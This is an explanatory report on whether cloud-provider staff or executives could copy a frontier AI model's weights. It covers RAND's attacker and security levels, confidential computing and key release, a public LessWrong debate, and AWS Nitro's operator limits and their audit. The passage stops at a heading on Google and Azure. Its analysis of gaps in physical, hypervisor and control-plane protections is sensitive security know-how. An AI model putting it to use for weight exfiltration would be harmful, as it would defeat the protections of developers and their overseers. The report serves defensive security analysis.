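# Could cloud-provider staff copy a frontier AI model's weights? The evidence on people with machine access but no authorised weight access

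## Where the weights are and who can reach the machines

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A language model such as Claude or Gemini turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights in a long, fixed series of steps called the architecture, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights until the output is good, without changing the architecture. Nearly everything that separates a capable model from an untrained one is in the weights, which fit in ordinary computer files.

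Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the expense of making it, because the weights embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights for this reason. To run the model, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for models of that time. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer can remember it, many people need to know it, and it may be possible to infer it from the structure of the weights. A thief with all three can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

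The saving has grown since then. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $8.9 billion on computing in half a year, less than a third of it on serving customers.

### Why copies sit in other companies' buildings

The developer trained the model and owns its weights, the cloud provider owns and operates the machines the model runs on, and the user sends in questions and gets answers back. The developer may rent bare machines and run its own software on them, or the provider may offer the model as one of its own services, as Amazon does with Bedrock. Either way, the weights have to be on the provider's hardware.

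Most leading developers do not own the accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation, such as GPUs) that they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so they have little choice about putting their weights on other companies' machines. Epoch AI reports that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such firms. Every group of chips that answers requests must hold the weights in its own memory, so a developer that serves more users makes more copies.

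Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing indicate how its computing is spread across providers. The company is to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft just under $45 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A Chinese business news report, 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), adds agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion and with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda for more than $40 billion each. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to sign deals to unexpected demand for Anthropic's products. Some of these providers also compete with Anthropic; Google, for example, sells its own Gemini models.

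Developers do not publish lists of the sites that hold their models, and a contract for computing power does not prove that a site holds a particular model. In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka concluded from the regions where Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude that copies were in a large number of ordinary data centres. This is an inference, but it is hard to see how the companies could serve so many regions from a handful of buildings.

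### How large the files are

The size of a model's weights is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the bytes used to store each one. Developers can store each weight in two bytes, one byte or half a byte, with more bytes giving more precision. A trillion parameters therefore take up two terabytes, one terabyte or half a terabyte.

Leading American developers do not publish their models' parameter counts, so this estimate starts from an open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Moonshot stores them at about half a byte each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The weights of a frontier model, meaning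 one of the most capable of its time, therefore take up between a few hundred gigabytes and several terabytes.

RAND counted the weights' size as an advantage for defenders, since a huge transfer is easier to notice or block. The speed of exfiltration (copying data out of the place where it is meant to stay) over a network depends on the connection. One terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic has said it may limit outgoing bandwidth on the servers that hold readable weights. That would not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, and a single drive can hold several terabytes, so size is a weaker defence against a person on the site than against a remote hacker.

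Inside the data centre, a large model's weights are also split across several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of an NVIDIA B200, a recent accelerator, as 183 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six of them. Someone who managed to read the memory of one chip would usually get only a fraction of the model.

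### Why the chip must be able to read them

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. A developer can easily encrypt weights stored on a disk or sent over a network. To run the model, however, the chip has to multiply by the actual numbers, because multiplying by scrambled ones gives a useless result. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models require. The weights therefore exist in readable form at some point on a machine that the cloud provider owns.

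Asad and Grunseid list who or what could read the weights on an ordinary server, from memory or from the connections between chips, given sufficient privileges: the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines), the host's operating system, another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It uses hardware to protect data while a processor is using it, and its designers assume that an attacker, who could be the machine's own operator, may control everything outside a small protected area. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims only to reduce the operator's ability to reach the data until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable", so an attack may still be possible.

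The protected area is a trusted execution environment, or TEE, which can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. The hardware keeps the operating system and the hypervisor out of the TEE's memory and disables the debugging tools that would let an engineer watch the program run. For AI, the protection must also extend to the accelerator, which is a separate chip. Some accelerators have their own TEE, while others rely on the main processor's.

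Attestation lets a TEE prove remotely what software it is running. As the machine starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software being loaded, then signs the set of fingerprints with a secret key. The developer, or a system acting for the developer, compares them with the fingerprints of the approved software. The proof is reliable only if the signing key stays secret, because anyone who stole the key could forge the proof. It covers the software and the machine's settings, but doesn't show who is physically near the machine.

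A key management service (KMS) holds encryption keys and controls which requests may use them. With a KMS, reading the weights depends on having permission under the service's policy, which can require a valid attestation, rather than on knowing a key. The KMS may run in the developer's account at the same cloud provider, on the developer's own machine, or inside the TEE. RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the two highest levels in effect require keys to stay inside the TEE.

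### From storage to the chip

In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a weight file goes through these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and places the encrypted file in cloud storage. A thief who copied it there could not read it, but could keep it in the hope of obtaining the key later.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE, and the loader receives the encrypted file.
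3. The loader sends the KMS an attestation, together with a temporary public key that it has just generated.
4. The KMS checks the attestation against its policy. If the two match, it locks the decryption key with the loader's temporary key, so that only this loader can open it, and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory.
6. The loader passes the weights to the accelerators. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in confidential mode, the hardware encrypts both the link from processor to accelerator and the links between accelerators.
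7. Each accelerator keeps its slice in its own memory, in a form it can compute with, for as long as the model is answering requests.

Real systems may lack some of these protections. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written to accompany the design, Anthropic said that its work was early and that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. In the meantime, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data centre and the hypervisor. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing slowed well-configured models on Blackwell chips by about 1 to 3 per cent, though they assumed the protection worked and did not test it.

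The list also covers only one stage of a model's life cycle. Weights are readable during training unless training takes place inside a TEE, and an insecure backup would expose them even if all seven steps were followed.

### Four kinds of machine access

Machine access here means the ability to touch, administer or reconfigure a machine that processes weights, with or without permission to read them. There are four kinds, which differ considerably in what they give a would-be thief.

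The simplest kind of access is physical. Technicians replace failed drives, swap circuit boards and trace cables. They may have no password for anything that runs on the server, but they can get at its memory and the connections between its chips, which no remote intruder can do.

Administrators of the host or the hypervisor work at a keyboard, and with enough privileges they can read the memory of a customer's virtual machine on a server without confidential computing. Confidential computing hardware is supposed to block this, so an administrator would need a flaw in the hardware or its software.

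A third group of people run the control plane, the administrative systems that start, stop, copy and reconfigure machines and their security policies. They may never go near a server. Their position matters because anyone allowed to edit the key management service (KMS) policy on who can decrypt is technically able to decrypt, since that person can add a new name to the list, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. They add that a cloud provider that hosts the KMS has physical and network access to it and could bypass the policy. How far a particular provider prevents this depends on its design.

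The last factor is authority over the people who do these things. A senior executive at a cloud provider may be unable to log in to any server, but can assign staff, approve exceptions and tell supervisors to ignore what staff are doing. Executive buy-in means that such an executive approves or orders the copying. It adds no technical ability, but it can bring together people whose separate jobs would otherwise let them act as checks on each other.

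Authorised weight access is another matter: it is permission from the developer to read or handle the weights themselves. A technician can have years of machine access and never receive it. Nor does permission always bring the power to make a copy, because a developer can let its own researchers work with a model through restricted interfaces that never hand over the whole file. Job titles vary between companies, but the usual position at a cloud provider is roughly this:

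| Role | What the job puts within reach | What it normally lacks | Authorised weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Servers, drives, cables, memory modules | Administrator log-ins, keys | None |
| Systems administrator | Host software and hypervisor, or the control plane | Unsupervised time with the hardware; often one person has only part of the system | Normally none |
| Security staff | Doors, cameras, access logs, alarms | A working need to open or reconfigure servers | None |
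| Executive | The people in the other three rows | Hands-on access and, often, the skill to use it | Normally none; a few may have it under contract |

No single role in the table has all the access needed to copy the weights. Technicians can reach a chip, but the data moving in and out of it may be encrypted. Administrators may be able to change a policy, but doing so leaves a record that someone else reviews. The main risk from security staff is that they might fail to report a problem.

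### The question and the evidence

Habryka and members of Anthropic's staff have disagreed publicly about how hard it would be for people with machine access, but no authorised weight access, to get a readable copy of Claude's weights, and how much easier it would be if an executive ordered the supervisors to stand aside. Nobody has published the test that would settle this, in which a cloud provider's own employees try to copy a frontier model's weights from a working server, first under normal supervision and then without it.

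The available evidence is indirect. Security specialists have given estimates, some drawing on knowledge of real systems that they cannot describe. Cloud providers publish their designs and have paid outside firms to check parts of them. University researchers have attacked secure processors in laboratories, which shows what someone with time and equipment can extract from the hardware but leaves out the guards, cameras and colleagues in a real data centre. Other studies look at the accelerators, where the weights are held for most of the time they are in use. The evidence about people includes arguments about how many can be involved in a secret scheme before one of them talks, court cases against employees who stole from technology companies, and a few episodes in which a company itself ordered the spying. Developers' safety policies and reports to regulators are also relevant, mainly because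 they show which attackers the developers promise to stop and which they leave out.

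## What experts estimate, and where they disagree

Most published estimates of how well developers protect their weights use terms from one RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report lists ways someone might steal a frontier model's weights and estimates how likely different attackers would be to succeed at each. It relies heavily on interviews with 32 people: six government specialists in information security; six prominent people from the security industry; 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; four independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies; and only two specialists in insider threats. None of these groups consists of people who run cloud data centres, though some interviewees may have had that experience.

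### RAND's attackers and attacks

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an attack. OC1 is roughly one person with limited training, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 is an ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories, so a system at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

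OC3 includes insiders as well as crime syndicates. Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they start with access that a syndicate lacks. The two share a category because defending against either requires about the same investment from a company, although the defences differ in part.

The authors then list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. These range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. They usually required a documented case of real use to include a vector, but they included a few on the word of several experts because the evidence is not public.

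Each category of attacker has a score from 1 to 5 for each vector. A 1 means an up to 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The authors collected estimates from the experts, showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The scores are therefore the authors' judgement of where opinion centred, not a true average.

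The scores below are for the vectors closest to the case of cloud-provider staff. Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) score 1 on all of these vectors.

| Attack vector | Crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Ordinary state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Evading locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 |
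| Defeating tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The high score for bribery at OC3 is partly due to a broad definition, which includes employees who already have a grudge or are committed to a cause, as well as people who do not understand what they are helping with. The authors point out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and can choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs.

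Organisational leverage means that an investor or business partner gains power over a company and uses that power to get access. Organisationally approved access, RAND's closest category to executive buy-in, means that some or all of a company's executives knowingly cooperate, perhaps for money.

Tamper-resistant hardware, such as smartcards and dedicated modules for storing keys, has the lowest scores in the table. Even the most capable states get a 3, about an even chance, and the authors thought that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the skill to break it. But they wrote that someone with physical access to an ordinary machine can usually get useful access to the information on it, and that encryption alone does not prevent this. So it matters a great deal whether an AI server is more like an ordinary computer or a smartcard.

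### How far the scores apply to a cloud provider

A score is the chance that a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in a category succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 security. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, its score is for a company that has that defence. Success means making progress towards the weights, even if the attacker still has a long way to go. The scores also account for whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk.

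So the 4 for bribery means that a bribe would probably bring a crime syndicate a step closer to the weights at a company with fairly basic security. It does not mean that the syndicate would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting a copy of Claude.

Large cloud providers presumably guard their data centres better than an average technology company guards its servers, which would make the scores too high for an outsider. Some of the scores are probably too low for the provider's own staff. Much of the difficulty of direct physical access is getting to the server, which technicians do as part of their job. The vendor score covers an attacker who compromises a supplier, but not a supplier that attacks its own customer. The score for approved access partly reflects how likely an attacker is to persuade executives, so it does not show whether the copying would work once they had agreed.

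An executive at the provider also fits the attacker categories poorly. OC3 includes outsiders with skill and money but no access, and insiders with access but little skill or money. An executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could combine all three, because the company employs hardware and security engineers, can easily spend $1 million, and already has people in the building. Those resources look more like OC4 or OC5, but a company lacks the legal cover that a state gives its spies and a state's power to intercept communications. RAND's scale has no category for this mixture, because each category is defined as having all the capacities of the ones before it.

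The experts disagreed most about the kinds of attack relevant to this report. Nevo and colleagues found little variation in opinion on ordinary hacking, but "very varied responses" on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (which includes bribery). The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation.

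The experts generally regarded insiders as a serious risk that deserved a lot of effort. They also agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the authors called it nascent and not ready for production. Confidential computing is the measure aimed most directly at a machine's operator, so this agreement suggests that ordinary hosting left a gap the experts wanted to close. It doesn't show how easily someone could exploit that gap.

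### Which level developers have reached

RAND's descriptions of the security levels give more detail about cloud hosting than the scores do. At SL1, weights can sit in an ordinary provider's data centre. At SL2, such a data centre meets the requirement for guards and restricted entry. SL3 requires a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND lists Amazon's GovCloud, a separate service for government work, as acceptable and standard Amazon hosting as unacceptable. SL3 also requires that no other organisation share the machines and that no third-party service have access to the weights.

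SL4 is stricter still, requiring that the developer's hardware have at least its own room and that no one or two people can get to it without further approval. Nevo and colleagues suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet the storage requirements at this level, although a more specialised one might. They thought that no system connected to the internet could meet SL5 at the time. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on American government standards for rooms that hold classified information.

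Newer estimates mostly put developers in the lower half of the scale. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. RAND was more cautious in a later report on protecting the research insights behind models, saying that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single level. It says that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that better protection for facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

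In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo concluded from what the companies had promised that they did not plan to secure their systems robustly. One example is Google DeepMind's plan to raise security to SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. However, a company may do better than it has promised.

None of these estimates is specifically about the copies at cloud providers. If Habryka is right that copies of Claude sit in ordinary data centres, an SL3 rating for those copies is hard to reconcile with RAND's description, which excludes standard Amazon hosting, though RAND allows that a company may reach the same protection in another way. Even a genuine SL3 would only answer the question for a technician acting alone or with a few friends, because an executive who can assign a team of engineers is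 a stronger attacker than SL3 assumes.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. This is some evidence that theft is difficult or rare, but weak evidence about cloud providers, because a provider that copied a customer's weights would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Habryka's argument

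Habryka (2025) makes the most detailed public argument that a cloud provider could copy a frontier model's weights, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is where Anthropic sets out its safety commitments. Habryka's main complaint was that the company had promised more than it could deliver, and to support it he had to argue that the copying was feasible. Whether the policy covers a provider's staff at all is a separate dispute.

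He starts by inferring from a list of regions that copies of Claude are in ordinary data centres, and adds that these lack the extensive precautions of the providers' high-security government clouds. The list is good evidence of where the copies are but weaker evidence of how they are protected, because a company can add protection to particular machines in an ordinary building without announcing it.

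Habryka then argues that Anthropic would not notice someone gaining physical access to the machines. He thinks it quite unlikely that the company has its own cameras in those buildings, or records of physical access that the provider cannot alter. Even with cameras, he thinks Anthropic could hardly confirm that they covered the right servers. His argument is plausible, but he offers no evidence, and the contracts that would settle the question are private.

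Habryka writes that if a senior executive gave the order, a corporate espionage team would have "virtually unlimited physical access" to machines holding the weights in at least one data centre. One site would be enough, because the team needs only one readable copy. He assumes that the guards, supervisors and record-keepers there would go along with the order or fail to notice.

Finally, he claims that a competent team with such access could extract the weights "without too much difficulty". He gives two reasons. First, it is extremely hard to protect a machine from someone with unlimited physical access to it. RAND's experts thought roughly the same about ordinary machines. Second, he says that most of the measures in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design for protecting weights in use are not standard practice, and he reads the design's publication as a sign that Anthropic's data centres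 do not fully comply with it.

That second reason is weaker as he states it, because a company can publish a better design even if its current system isn't easy to break. But Anthropic said it still relied on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. This supports him to some extent, since those providers are the attackers in his scenario.

In a later comment Habryka went further, writing that even a "mildly sophisticated" security team could get the weights if it had unlimited access to a typical rack while it was running Claude. That may be true if the accelerators' memory can be read with the right equipment, but it conflicts with RAND's scores if the weights are behind tamper-resistant hardware. RAND gave crime syndicates less than a 20 per cent chance of defeating such protection. Habryka was also less certain than his phrasing suggests. He said his view that senior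 people at Google could probably take the weights was a best guess, based on a few dozen hours of thought and decent familiarity with computer security.

### His numbers

Habryka thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of this kind of work. He saw about a 6 per cent chance that, within a year, any of the three would consider it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights in this sort of way.

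The first estimate is about whether a capable team exists, and the second is about whether a company would decide to use one, which depends mostly on motive and the odds of getting caught. Neither estimates whether an attempt would succeed. They also overlap, because a company with no capable team is less likely to think an attempt worthwhile, so it would be wrong to multiply them. Habryka described in words how likely a capable team with an executive's backing would be to obtain the weights, but neither he nor his critics gave a number.

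The year he had in mind ended in November 2026. The forecast is hard to judge, because a company that considered the theft and decided against it would leave no public trace, and one that succeeded might not either.

In a separate exchange on LessWrong, he also offered to bet at two-to-one odds on whether an independent expert, acceptable to both sides, would think Anthropic was likely to withstand this kind of insider. Someone who offers those odds should be at least two-thirds confident of winning, so the offer is a useful measure of his confidence, though the bet was on an expert's opinion and not on the result of a test.

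### The replies from Anthropic

Two people at Anthropic replied under Habryka's post. One of them, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied the protections required by its policy everywhere it deployed its models, including cloud environments, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with high-level executive buy-in. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the policy already excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, and made some other remarks off the record.

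Clinton may well know the answer but be unable to give it, because a security officer has good reasons not to describe defences in public, as Habryka acknowledged. Clinton has said publicly which protections Anthropic applies and which attackers it has promised to stop, but did not claim that an attempt by a provider would fail.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, guessed that it is "quite difficult" for people who can log in to the same machines, but have no authorised access to the weights, to copy them out. He said he was not personally confident of this and gave no technical reasons. He was not new to the subject, since Nevo and colleagues thank both him and Clinton for their help with the RAND report.

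Karnofsky also pointed out that people with permission to use the weights cannot always take them. This is correct where people have to work through restricted interfaces, but someone who opens up the server bypasses those interfaces. Habryka replied that he was talking about people with physical access and enough executive support to get past supervision.

Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners with an executive's approval. That does not quite contradict Habryka's 50 per cent, because a company may employ people capable of such theft without having organised them into a team to do it. A large cloud provider needs people who understand attacks on hardware in order to defend its own.

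### The other defences

The sharpest objection came from Dave Kasten, another LessWrong commenter, in the exchange where Habryka offered the bet. Habryka had pointed out that the providers did not offer a "zero trust" arrangement, in which the developer does not have to trust the provider. Kasten replied that this was not news. He said companies routinely rent machines from providers they have to trust to some degree, and make up for it with what security people call compensating controls: guards, monitoring, limits on who can do what, and checks on the provider's procedures. He said Habryka had done no analysis to show that these controls were insufficient.

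Kasten then listed defences that an insider might have to get through. As he understood it, while the model ran, its weights were kept in a fairly locked-down trusted execution environment (TEE), which received its keys from a secure hardware module only as needed, inside a building whose operators already guarded against insiders. He added that the same providers run top-secret computing for the American government, so they presumably know as much as anyone about stopping insiders.

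If all those layers are in place, Habryka's short argument is not enough, because he would have to explain how the team gets past each one. Kasten is also right that the lack of a zero-trust arrangement does not by itself show that theft would be easy. But some of his list is assumption. He presented the TEE only as his understanding, and Anthropic's statement that some accelerators lacked full support suggests that this protection is not in place everywhere. A company that can run top-secret clouds in a very secure building also does not necessarily run all its buildings that way, and Habryka answered that, as far as he knew, Claude was in the ordinary ones.

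Another weakness of the compensating controls here is that many of them belong to the provider. Its guards, access records and internal investigators may be excellent protection against a dishonest technician, but the provider's management ultimately controls them. Kasten suggested that Anthropic might be making sure Amazon followed its procedures against insiders. That would help most if Anthropic's checks did not depend on information that an Amazon executive could control.

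Habryka replied that a senior executive who wanted a copy could go to a server and extract the weights from the hardware. He said nobody he had spoken to in computer security thought data in the memory of a normal cloud server would be safe from that. He had also asked one or two Anthropic employees, who were not up to date on the company's arrangements and did not want to commit themselves, and none reacted as if Anthropic was likely to be robust against it. This is hearsay from people he chose to ask, so it is some evidence of what security people tend to believe but hardly any evidence about a particular server.

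Kasten also wrote, in support of the other side, that even a zero-trust design might not be enough, because Amazon and Microsoft employ former state hackers who routinely attacked such networks in their previous jobs. This makes it more believable that a provider could put together a capable team, whether or not it has one now.

Another commenter defended the providers on technical grounds, using Amazon as the example of a competent company. The commenter wrote that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, can get into customers' data, and that an outside firm had checked the design. In the commenter's view, Habryka's claim that executives could more or less walk up to the machines confused being near a server with having access to what is on it. Habryka conceded that nobody can just walk up and take the data. He said his argument was about what people can do to hardware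 when they have unlimited access to it, and he cited the long history of hardware attacks. A server with no administrator login protects well against people who try to get in through software, but it protects against people who physically attack the hardware only if the chips and the connections between them also resist tampering.

### Where they part on the facts

The participants were often talking about different attackers. Karnofsky's guess is about people who can log in to a machine. The commenter who cited Amazon meant individual operators facing restrictions they cannot switch off. Kasten meant insiders in a building where supervision still works, while Habryka meant a team with orders from their superiors and physical possession of a server. It could be true both that a lone administrator would find the weights very hard to copy and that Habryka's team could get them.

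Some of the disagreement is about facts, however, and evidence could settle it:

- Whether the weights are inside a TEE at every site, and whether its protection extends to the accelerators. Kasten believed that the weights ran in a fairly locked-down one. Habryka doubted that ordinary data centres offered enough, and Anthropic has described its support for the technology as incomplete.
- Whether such protection would hold against someone who can take the server apart. Nevo and colleagues noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not then include protection against physical attack. If that is still the case, Kasten's list of defences has a hole in it even where every item is in place.
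- How much of the supervision a single executive can switch off, and whether the developer would find out. Habryka assumes that one senior person can clear the way in at least one building. Kasten assumes that the checks would keep working, at least until someone shows otherwise.
- How many people have machine access. Habryka thought that 2,000 to 3,000 people might have access to systems that process the weights, or be able to request it. Karnofsky expected those outside Anthropic to be fewer than those inside it, and did not believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access. The second half of his answer is about permission, which is a different and presumably much smaller number. Habryka later wrote of hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, who had both the opportunity and a motive.
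- Whether any provider could assemble a team with the necessary skills without outsiders noticing. Habryka's 50 per cent is the only published figure, and he did not explain how he arrived at it.

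## What cloud providers' designs promise and what auditors checked

The LessWrong commenter who defended Amazon was presumably describing the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath every type of virtual machine that Amazon has introduced since early 2018. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori, a vice-president at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, writes that a typical commercial hypervisor gives administrators full access to the server, but that Nitro has no user with that access.

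### How Nitro keeps operators out

In a Nitro server, customers' virtual machines run on the main board, while separate cards handle everything that deals with the outside world: the network, storage and Amazon's management commands. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the cards have their own processors and firmware (software built into a piece of hardware), which Amazon designs. Management commands from Amazon's control plane can reach the server only through a card called the Nitro Controller.

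The server checks its own software each time it starts:

1. The Controller begins with code fixed in its chip at the factory and verifies the next pieces of firmware.
2. A small chip that guards keys, the trusted platform module (TPM), releases the keys to the remaining software only if nothing has changed. Otherwise the server drops out of service.
3. A security chip on the main board stops the main processors from starting until the Controller has verified their firmware too.
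4. The Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor onto the main board.

This hypervisor has no network connection, no ordinary file system and no shell, so a person has nowhere to type commands on it. An operator who needs to do maintenance sends one of a fixed set of commands to the Controller, which checks the operator's permission and logs the request. According to AWS, none of these commands gives access to customer data, even for operators with the highest privileges. The design also means that AWS engineers cannot investigate a rare fault on the live server and have to reproduce it on separate debugging machines with the customer's help. This inconvenience makes AWS's claim more believable, since a company with a secret login would have less need to put up with it.

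These limits are technical, so they hold for an individual administrator even if the administrator's boss wants them lifted. They are less fixed for the company as a whole. AWS can replace the entire hypervisor on a running server with hardly any effect on customers' machines, as long as the new version has a valid signature. This lets AWS fix security flaws quickly. In principle, it would also let Amazon weaken the limits on servers that already hold readable weights, if enough of the people who write, review and sign the software cooperated.

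### Rules and contracts

Other protections depend on people following rules. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data centre floor, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. Authorised staff escort all visitors, and AWS logs its employees' entries and routinely audits the logs. Drives that have held customer data stay under AWS's control until staff have securely decommissioned them. These rules would make it hard for a technician to walk out with a drive, but a developer worried about AWS itself would have to rely on AWS to enforce them.

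In its service terms, updated in May 2026, AWS makes a contractual promise that its staff have no technical means to read or copy customers' content on a Nitro machine. It also promises not to use customers' content to compete with them, which forbids the theft Habryka had in mind. A developer could presumably sue over a breach, but only if it discovered the breach.

The promise about Nitro machines protects AWS's customers from AWS, so it offers less protection when Amazon itself sells access to a model. In Bedrock, the model runs in an Amazon account that the developer cannot enter, so Amazon is both the operator of the server and the customer using it. Bedrock's basic safeguard is a policy about who may log in. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes it as giving each operator only the access that a task requires, for as long as the task requires it, and logging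 and auditing what they do.

Mantle, the newer software that runs Bedrock's models, replaces much of this with technical limits. Its machines have no remote login tools and accept only signed updates, and the services that handle weights must pass attestation. All Bedrock models now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS says the purpose is to keep operators away from users' prompts and answers. The same barriers should help protect weights, but AWS makes no explicit promise to developers about the weights.

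### What NCC Group examined

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, in late 2022 to check what it said about Nitro. For the firm, Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, assessed seven claims:

- No employee can log in to a host, meaning the physical server beneath a customer's virtual machine.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
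- No employee can get at customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network drives.
- No employee can get at encrypted data crossing the network.
- Administrative commands always require proof of identity and permission.
- AWS always logs the use of these commands.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

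Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They found no emergency procedure for switching the protections off, though many secure systems have one. They also judged that the procedures for writing and approving software would stop even someone with a Nitro developer's access from secretly adding unauthorised functions.

The auditors based these conclusions on interviews with senior engineers on the Nitro team, including its lead, and on internal documents, which they read on an AWS system and could not take copies of. One document was partly blacked out. The auditors did no hands-on testing and did not review in detail how AWS had built the components. They wrote that they could not vouch that what AWS told them was accurate or that the real system matched the design.

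Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the review more generously. They point out that outsiders have difficulty verifying how a provider has implemented its limits on operators, then cite NCC as having verified this for Nitro. NCC found only that Nitro does what Amazon claims if Amazon built it as described. This is still useful, because a design with an obvious way in for administrators would have failed the review.

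The review left out most of what Habryka's scenario depends on. Redford and Kuan did not assess building security, the hypervisor, the firmware or the Nitro cards, and they excluded a general assessment of the control plane. They either excluded attackers with physical access or left them to a separate study. They describe protections that begin at the factory but did not check the manufacturing.

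The review also didn't cover changes ordered from above. Redford and Kuan gave no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether "chosen or compelled" in the French edition's words. (The German edition, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, has the same disclaimer without that phrase.) Their confidence also rests partly on motive, as they argue that AWS employees have no reason to have access to customer data and that giving it to them would go against the company's business goals. This is a fair assumption about a technician's job, but it fails if an executive decides the company wants the data.

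They also credit Amazon with limiting the damage from a successful attack. Quotas restrict how many machines one person's commands can affect, so that an abuse would do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. This is much less reassuring for an AI developer than for most customers, because the few servers that run one copy of a model together hold all of its weights.

No later public audit of Nitro's operator limits seems to have appeared, so the outside evidence is now more than three years old.

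### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

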